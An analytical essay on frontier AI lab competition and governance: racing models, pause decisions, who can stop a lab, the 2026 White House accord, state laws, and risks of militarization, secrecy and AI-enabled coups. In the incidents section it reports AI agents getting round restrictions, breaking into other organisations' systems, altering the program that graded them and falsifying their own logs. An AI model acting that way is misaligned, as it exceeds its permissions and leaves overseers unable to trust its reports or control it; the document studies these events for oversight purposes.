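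The endorsements are weak evidence of restraint. Outside evaluators can check whether a lab keeps its promises, which matters for any later agreement, but a lab can admit them without slowing down. Slowing the labs would take an agreement among all of them, which they may not be free to make. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would require government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and a safety agreement could resemble that. By November the risk was serious enough that three lawyers, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), published advice for the labs in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

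Development did not slow noticeably in the two months after the essay. On 9 November Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released its Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 models the same month, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News reports that METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The comparison shows how much speed Anthropic would lose by slowing down, but it can't show that the company ignored its chief executive's advice, because most of the year it covers came before September.

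Anthropic made its largest concession on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary measures and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Smaller research projects continued.

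Amodei seems to think a lab can wait longer if its competitors must wait too. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help build a successor, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei wants an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for such work under rules that would bind everyone.

OpenAI made a similar argument on the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that labs agree on capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI also complained that it often has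 to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

OpenAI suggested measuring the thresholds by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and said it would publish its own progress. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium, and labs could hardly enforce an agreement about capability without measuring it. Publishing the figures without an agreement would be the worst combination, because Armstrong and colleagues' result about information would then apply, and a lab that learns it is slightly behind may take more risks to catch up.

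### Whether voluntary restraint refutes the mechanism

Competing labs clearly don't have to use every day available to them. OpenAI's two pauses are only modest evidence, because both followed failures in its own systems. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, since Amodei says no incident prompted it.

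Amodei also thinks competition can make labs safer through what he calls a "race to the top". A company adopts a responsible practice and recruits people who care about it, and its rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice brought them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in it. This is a real incentive that Armstrong and colleagues left out. It probably works best for practices that rivals can copy with little sacrifice. For example, a rival can publish a safety report to please job candidates without giving up three months of progress.

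The strategy also has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. It works better for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade.

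The length of the pauses fits the racing mechanism quite well. One lasted two weeks, another lasted 11 days, and a third, by Anthropic, is planned to last at least six weeks. By Amodei's account, only a few months usually separate the American labs from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A lab with a three-month lead that waited six weeks would lose half of it but still be ahead. The model allows for such a pause, because a leader can use some of its lead for safety. It would be much harder to explain with this model why a lab kept waiting while a rival overtook it. No lab is known to have done that in 2026, and Anthropic's decision in January may be the first real test.

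The labs may also exaggerate how little choice they have. The belief that no lab can stop alone is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and common standards could protect established labs from newcomers. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, so the company has a choice even when its rivals carry on. It continues because it thinks it can make AI safe and that leaving the field to others would be worse.

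A government has an advantage over any lab because it can order every company in its territory to slow down at once. The usual objection is that states race too. Amodei, for example, rejects a complete pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. AI executives have helped spread this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

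In the racing model, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them. A state takeover therefore helps only if it reduces the number of teams by a larger factor than it increases enmity. Suppose two national projects with an enmity of 1 replaced five labs with an enmity of 0.5. The chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 50%. If every team knew the others' capabilities, as intelligence agencies would try to ensure for national projects, the chance would be about 67% both before and after the takeover.

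## Who can stop a private lab

A lab can halt its own work, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, but it is less clear who could halt a lab whose chief executive wanted to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as requiring someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the work while stopping can still change the outcome, and who must answer for failing to do so. Under this definition, a right to warn, audit or publish is not enough.

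Under a proposed test, a lab that claims someone can stop it should name the person who decides and give the date the arrangement took effect. It should publish a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone objected. It should also show that somebody has used the power to stop the lab or tested it under independent observation, or admit that nobody has. OpenAI's history supports this last requirement, since it suggests that a power can look secure until someone tries to use it. The requirement may still seem harsh, because the power may improve people's behavior even if nobody uses it.

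### OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board clearly had the legal authority to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

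The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode and concluded that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about product safety. The board would have been just as weak if it had been trying to stop a dangerous model, because the staff could have taken their knowledge elsewhere and Microsoft could have supplied the compute.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. A Foundation committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter can halt a model's release, on terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

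This arrangement passes part of the test because it has a date and a publicly named chair, although Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person rather than a committee to own each decision. The committee is not known to have blocked a release that management wanted. OpenAI showed that it could stop a release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but we still don't know whether the committee or Altman would have prevailed if they had disagreed. The two boards had nearly the same members when the reorganisation took effect, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

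### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company but elects and removes a majority of its directors. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to act through the board, first replacing directors if they disagreed.

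The seven co-founders decide most other shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that they jointly hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes, and that each founder has one vote on how to use it. Any four of them can therefore outvote all the public shareholders. This protects Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster, but offers much less protection if the founders agree and are wrong.

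The trust has not always held the board majority it is entitled to appoint. In early October 2026, before the company listed its shares, the board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust could fill four but had left one empty, so there were three trust-appointed directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

It is also unclear how easily others can overrule the trust. loops found no way to do so in the company's certificate of incorporation at that time, but presumed that the trust's agreement, which is not public, contained one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later share prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee.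 KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model was dangerous.

Stopping could be very expensive for a private lab. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build their successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if this fails. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not known to have removed a director over safety. Amodei himself announced the delay to Anthropic's next model in November, so the delay didn't show whether anyone else could impose one on him.

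### Founder control at Meta and xAI

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about three-fifths of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. xAI became part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and SpaceX's stock-market listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Both companies meet the demand for a named decision-maker. Either man could probably stop a model if he wanted to, and could do it faster than a trust could replace a board.

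A private lab is harder to stop when its founder wants to continue. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted for years when activist shareholders raised children's safety at its annual meetings. The shareholders couldn't outvote Zuckerberg, though outsiders eventually made Meta pay. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18bn to resolve such concerns.

### Auditors and supervisors

As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no lab that had described anyone outside the company with the power to stop anything it does. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who will be able to inspect their work and perhaps publish findings. Amodei compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank does not choose whether to keep paying its supervisor. A supervisor can also escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can freeze a product or block a dividend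 if the bank does not comply.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose using contracts to turn the evaluators into supervisors. The labs would pay into a common fund under an independent body. A person who did not report to the chief executive could then block a lab from starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The arrangement could begin without a new law, but they argue that only a law would make it last.

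A contract seems a weak basis for the final power to stop a lab, because a lab in a desperate race could break it and pay damages. Even a power granted by law may go unused. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over the bank, but never used the strongest of them before it collapsed in 2023.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 provides for auditors but not supervisors. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that President Trump signed it with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the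 auditor.

The signatories agreed to a timetable on 3 December, according to CNA. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering other people's systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, but they will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by then. These deadlines may be the accord's most useful part, because outsiders can see whether a company has missed one.

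The accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose its auditor, and presumably replace one it dislikes. The signatories will also meet to write the standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and says plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

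The accord gives the government no right to inspect, fine or stop a lab. It leaves open putting its commitments into law "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fairly describes the enforcement, although an auditor's written warning could later matter in court.

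### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after signing the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Department of War, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October and counts its 120 days from then, which would move the deadline for its recommendations to 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early of breaches and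 attempts to get round safeguards. The Force's leaders told labs that they would not tolerate late notification. But in its account of the first meeting, the White House mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules.

The Force has a named chair and a deadline, but it cannot fine or stop a lab on its own. It can draw on the powers of its leaders' agencies. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies and sue them, and Michael has threatened to use export controls. A separate Justice Department task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI. Under the memorandum that created this task force, prosecutors should notify the task force on request when they seek to open an investigation and before they bring charges. According to the National Law Review (2026), this tends to slow investigations. It may therefore also delay the penalties that make official warnings credible.

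Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such an organisation could still have power over its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, oversees a self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers that can fine its members and bar them from the business. It can do this because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. An AI body with voluntary membership could do much less, since a lab could leave.

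### State and European law

California's 2025 law on frontier AI goes further than the accord in some respects because it carries penalties. A large developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131bn, so a single maximum fine would be less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

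The definition of an incident is narrow too. Under the 2025 law, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's computers without clearly triggering a report.

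New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and allows fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, which was the closest the bill came to letting the state stop a lab.

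Illinois has the strongest inspection rule of the three states because it requires safety audits. In October 2026 California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This could help with a problem in the accord, under which companies choose auditors by their own standards. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent evaluation nationally. Fines and audits may persuade a lab to stop, but they don't allow a state official to order it to stop.

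The European Commission can inspect frontier models, fine their providers and order models off the European market. Its fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. It is not known to have ordered a frontier model off the market. The AI Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a lab could lose control of a model in testing before the Commission's strongest powers clearly applied.

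### Lobbying over stop powers

The labs have helped decide how much power these laws give governments. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have let the attorney general ask a court to intervene. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and the 2025 law that replaced it had no shutdown requirement.

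Since then, the industry has put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100m from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own groups for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

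The labs therefore do not lobby as a single group, and New York passed its law despite the opposition. It is hard to tell how many votes the spending changed. But any legislator who proposes a power to stop labs must now expect an expensive campaign, possibly with labs on both sides. The companies bound by the rule can spend far more than most groups that favour it.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

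Several failures in 2026 tested whether those in charge of frontier systems knew what the systems were doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on a United Nations scientific panel's account of how OpenAI's agents got round restrictions during internal training and evaluations, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, by Anadolu Agency (2026), covers separate breaches, and MeriTalk describes how Anthropic's agents filed visa applications on a government website.

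| Incident | Began | Noticed | Disclosed | Who intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Unauthorised activity by May; attack on 11–13 July | OpenAI engineers saw some traffic in May; OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI later that month | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models enter real organisations' systems during tests | April | Late July, when Anthropic searched its records | Three cases on 30 July; a fourth in September | Anthropic |
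| Anthropic agents submit 20 incomplete visa applications | May to August | MeriTalk gives no date | Press reports in October | US officials told Anthropic to help fix the affected systems |

OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents at any time but didn't understand what they were doing. Its engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but the company didn't understand its wider significance until after an audit in July. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published outside accounts in late August, about six weeks after the attack.

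Anthropic discovered its breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search roughly 141,000 records of past evaluations. The search found three cases, the earliest about three months old. Anthropic deserves some credit for searching and for publishing the results. But nobody could have ordered a stop during those three months, because nobody with the authority to do so knew about the breaches.

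US officials intervened over the visa applications, but only afterwards. Clayton said they immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems and prevent a repeat. He also used the case to argue for mandatory reporting, which would help officials only with incidents that a lab had itself discovered. An inspector with access to the lab's records might have found the earlier breaches sooner.

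Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest measuring this lag. For each new system, a lab would publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. They treat a widening gap as a warning rather than proof of danger, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality. The lab would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next major step. The figures could not come from the AI systems. During the July evaluations, OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs.

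### Who may hand decisions to AI

All these arrangements assume that a person will make the final decision. In late November 2026, the labs argued publicly about whether that would remain true. Axios reported that executives at other labs were criticising the idea, which it described as widespread at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent AI take over some of their decisions. Mowshowitz thinks the criticism came largely from OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and so benefits if people accept the criticism.

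Amodei denied it, calling the transfer of governance to AI "a terrible idea". He compared it to autocracy, whose defenders have long claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, a society should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, whether to an autocrat or to AI. He distinguished rule by AI from letting AI complete whole tasks, such as designing a drug, which he often supports. He wants limits considered for AI that builds its own successors, and says that no single decision-maker should settle all such questions.

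Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence he found was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which he doubts had full company approval. The newsletter Obsolete cites another internal slide, on which the co-founder Jared Kaplan described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". That slide suggests that at least one of the seven people who share control of the company once considered the idea, but it is several years old and so is poor evidence of what Anthropic plans now.

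Obsolete's main objection, which does not depend on Anthropic's slide, is that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build a machine meant to replace human labour, and Amodei and his rivals have already made that decision for everyone. This is an unusual demand, since democracies seldom vote before a company develops a technology, but few companies have warned that their product could kill everyone. When asked on CBS whether he would give the technology to the government, Amodei said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", then retreated to joint oversight that would take years to arrange. He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

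Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that lab leaders also claim this authority through how they write about the future. In essays published in 2024, Altman and Amodei both present powerful AI as inevitable and their own companies as indispensable to making it go well. Governments make similar claims, but they are formally accountable to voters. Barkett's close reading of the two essays can show how the leaders make their case, but not whether the public accepts it.

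People can reject a handover without having a way to avoid one. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also rejects the idea. Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes that people can stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, but he thinks this would require limiting the rate of progress, and he doesn't know how to set that limit. Mowshowitz concludes that the labs have no real plan, and that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

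People could also hand control to AI without anyone deciding to. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give control away "one delegation at a time", and each delegation may look reasonable. They propose that organisations keep a register in which every AI agent has a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions it needs and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. A company could still renew every agent without much thought, but someone would have to sign each renewal.

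## How state control can go wrong: militarization, secrecy and abuse of power

A government can order a lab to stop, and no board or auditor is known to have done that over a chief executive's lasting objection. But a government also commands an army and a police force, and can make revealing its activities a crime. It might treat frontier AI as a weapon and alarm its rivals, hide the technology from people who could find its faults, or use it against its own citizens.

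### Militarization

A government that takes custody of frontier AI for national security will probably judge each system by how much it adds to the country's lead. Officials then have reason to fund faster progress and to see safety delays as help to the enemy. Rival governments notice soldiers and intelligence officers working with the labs, assume hostile intent and speed up their own programmes. This seems to confirm the first government's fears, so it speeds up again.

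Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could start such a spiral with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. AGI usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people.

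Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. China's public conduct can't rule out a secret programme. But if China isn't racing, an American project to win the race could prompt it to start.

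Even limited cooperation between labs and the state can look like militarization from abroad. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. Chinese analysts take this as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a lab's own values. American analysts often assume that Beijing has effectively nationalized its labs. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, though outsiders would struggle to find such evidence if it existed.

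### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for an American race to superintelligence. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and care above all about survival. The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that if both are true, racing is a bad way for a state to protect itself.

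A decisive advantage would have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to match, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. A rational rival that saw this coming might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite an AI-race war game in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

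Better security can protect the project's lead by stopping spies from stealing its research and weights, but a rival that can't keep pace by stealing has more reason to attack. Strict security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, which makes it an easier target, and it may put off some of the best researchers.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise that superintelligence matters, but then there would be no race to win. It might hide its progress, although its data centres, electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might hold off attacking because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

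A state that avoided war could still lose control of the system. The sudden jump in capability that makes the advantage decisive also leaves little time to check whether methods for controlling weaker systems still work. If the state did keep control, the few people running the project would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had over its rivals. An American project meant to protect democracy from authoritarian rule could therefore end democracy in the United States.

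### Whether a large lead allows caution

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can give up part of its lead to get safety right. The United States could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead does allow more caution. But treating AI as a weapon increases enmity between teams, which reduces that caution. If every team knows the others' capability, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 when enmity is 1. The chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70% with the same lead.

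If Katzke and Futerman are right, a lead large enough to leave time for safety work may also be large enough to provoke an attack. Rendall and colleagues add that the government has to want to use the time that way. They say the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would have the goals its makers intended. This second objection seems more serious, because a government that took over AI development to beat its rivals would find it hard to slow down once it was ahead.

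The danger of war depends heavily on whether governments understand what is at stake, as Katzke and Futerman assume. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a rival might not attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and neither Washington nor Beijing would lightly bomb a nuclear-armed country over research that looked harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so a government might act differently if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to take precautions against losing control.

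### When restraint is rational

People who favour racing often assume that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think states face a trust dilemma instead. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists these last two figures in an unusual order, but their text describes this game.) Each state should therefore do what it expects the other to do.

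The payoffs show how much trust a state would need. Let *q* be the chance, in one state's opinion, that the other will hold back. Holding back has an expected payoff of 10*q*, and racing has an expected payoff of 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when

**q > 1/9**

On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections that are far from perfect would be enough to justify that much confidence.

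But Katzke and Futerman's figures are only illustrative, and the result depends on the payoff for racing alone. If racing alone is worth *T* instead of 2, the threshold becomes 1/(11 − *T*). At a *T* of 9, a state needs 50% confidence in its rival, and at 10 or more no amount of confidence is enough. Aschenbrenner in effect claims that *T* is high, because a winner with a healthy lead could make its system safe and then write the rules. The case for restraint therefore depends on persuading each government that winning alone would be nearly as dangerous as losing.

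The spiral can stop if each state can see that the other isn't racing. Inspectors must learn enough to reassure the other side without exposing unrelated military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for superintelligence because a project to build it would need enormous data centres and would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. The second point looks doubtful in 2026, because the labs training the most capable models also sell them to the public.

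A government can also interrupt the spiral earlier, and without anyone else's agreement, by giving the final decision on safety to an agency that gains nothing from military use. This would not reassure a rival that considered the agency a sham, but it would at least give someone inside the government a reason to argue for delay.

### Secrecy

A government that regards a model as a weapon will want to classify it, because security clearances, isolated networks and criminal penalties for leaks make weights harder to steal. But these measures also keep out independent researchers and journalists and make it harder for courts to examine what went wrong. With fewer people checking the system, mistakes are more likely to remain when it is put into use.

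Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, developed this argument in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in 2025. He estimated that a lab typically told the public about a new frontier capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected this delay to grow as labs approached AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention. AI would also be doing more of the research, so a lab could keep the secret among fewer people.

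Kokotajlo predicts that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the most advanced systems were trustworthy. An even smaller group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. This group might have to decide, for example, whether a system that had behaved well was pretending, or whether to spend time and money redesigning a system so that people could monitor its reasoning. Its members would also be under pressure to believe that the risks they had already taken were small.

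Kokotajlo thinks even a lab leader who wanted to seize power would bring in the White House. If the president knew nothing about the project, a whistleblower could alarm him into shutting it down, but if the lab had already persuaded him that secrecy was keeping a dangerous technology out of Chinese hands, he would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. State involvement could therefore protect a reckless lab from scrutiny. This is a prediction about motives, not a finding, but any arrangement in which the overseer helps keep the secret has the same weakness.

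Labs and governments both keep secrets, but governments can punish leaks more severely. California's 2025 AI law protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks. An employee of a classified project could go to prison for giving the same information to a newspaper. The employee might still be able to tell an inspector general or a congressional committee, but neither could openly ask outside experts whether the warning was right.

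Secrecy could hide the cause of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had belonged to a classified programme, officials could have withheld the agents' logs and blocked the outside reports by METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face would still have noticed the intrusion but might never have learned who was responsible. Other labs would then have had less reason to search their own records, which Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure.

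Secrecy can also make it hard to hold a government liable. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to give the court its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal on grounds of national security. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. A government that mishandled a frontier model could also claim that disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge would find it even harder to tell whether that was true.

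### What to keep secret

Kokotajlo once opposed openness about AGI because he feared it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that Chinese intelligence would probably find out what was happening. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. Such secrecy can leave voters knowing less about their government's AI than a foreign adversary does.

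AI Futures Project proposes keeping the weights secret while publishing much of the evidence about them. A lab whose models passed a set capability threshold would report the scores of its best internal systems. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it used internally, so they could look for dangerous behaviour. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believed its systems would not cause a catastrophe, and let employees criticise the document publicly without prior approval.

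A small group would still make the decisions, but many more people could point out its mistakes. Kokotajlo estimates that expert attention to safety would increase tenfold to a thousandfold. Counting researchers may overstate the benefit, since a few people with full access to the training process can find things that thousands of users can't. But those few people are the easiest for a government to silence.

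His argument about spying works better for China than for other American labs, which presumably can't spy as well. Publishing scores could therefore make the race between those labs more dangerous, as in the racing model. Delaying publication, or giving the scores only to an independent inspector, would reduce this problem. Safety cases seem better suited to immediate publication because they mostly help rivals to be careful.

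American policy has moved some way towards secrecy. According to The Cairo Review, the voluntary 30-day testing channel created in June 2026 includes classified benchmarks and confidentiality protections. It can be sensible to classify the details of a biological or cyber test, because they might help an attacker. But The Cairo Review doubts that the whole evaluation process should be classified, and it seems right. The public can't judge whether officials had good reasons to block or allow a model if it doesn't know what the tests measure.

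### How AI could weaken resistance to a coup

Rulers have always needed other people's help to seize or keep power, and those people can refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Legislators got inside and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police officers who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

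Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the check that soldiers and officials provide when they refuse orders. In their scenario, a government would first use AI systems and robots to do these people's work. Someone would then make those systems obey one person or a small group, who could give them orders that people would have refused. Military competition could speed up the replacement of soldiers, because a country that feared its rivals might act before it had adequate safeguards.

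Coup plotters might not need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out of the way. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their effect if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Once in power, the new rulers could replace the people who had helped them with AI. A dictator who no longer needed generals, tax collectors or engineers would have much less reason to keep them satisfied.

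A head of state could openly insist that military AI follow presidential orders above all others, perhaps on the grounds that a commander needs reliable weapons. The law might still forbid a coup, but the AI systems would not enforce that law. Davidson and colleagues call such obedience "singular loyalty." It is the most direct route to a coup for a head of state, who already lawfully commands the armed forces and can appoint the officials who buy their equipment.

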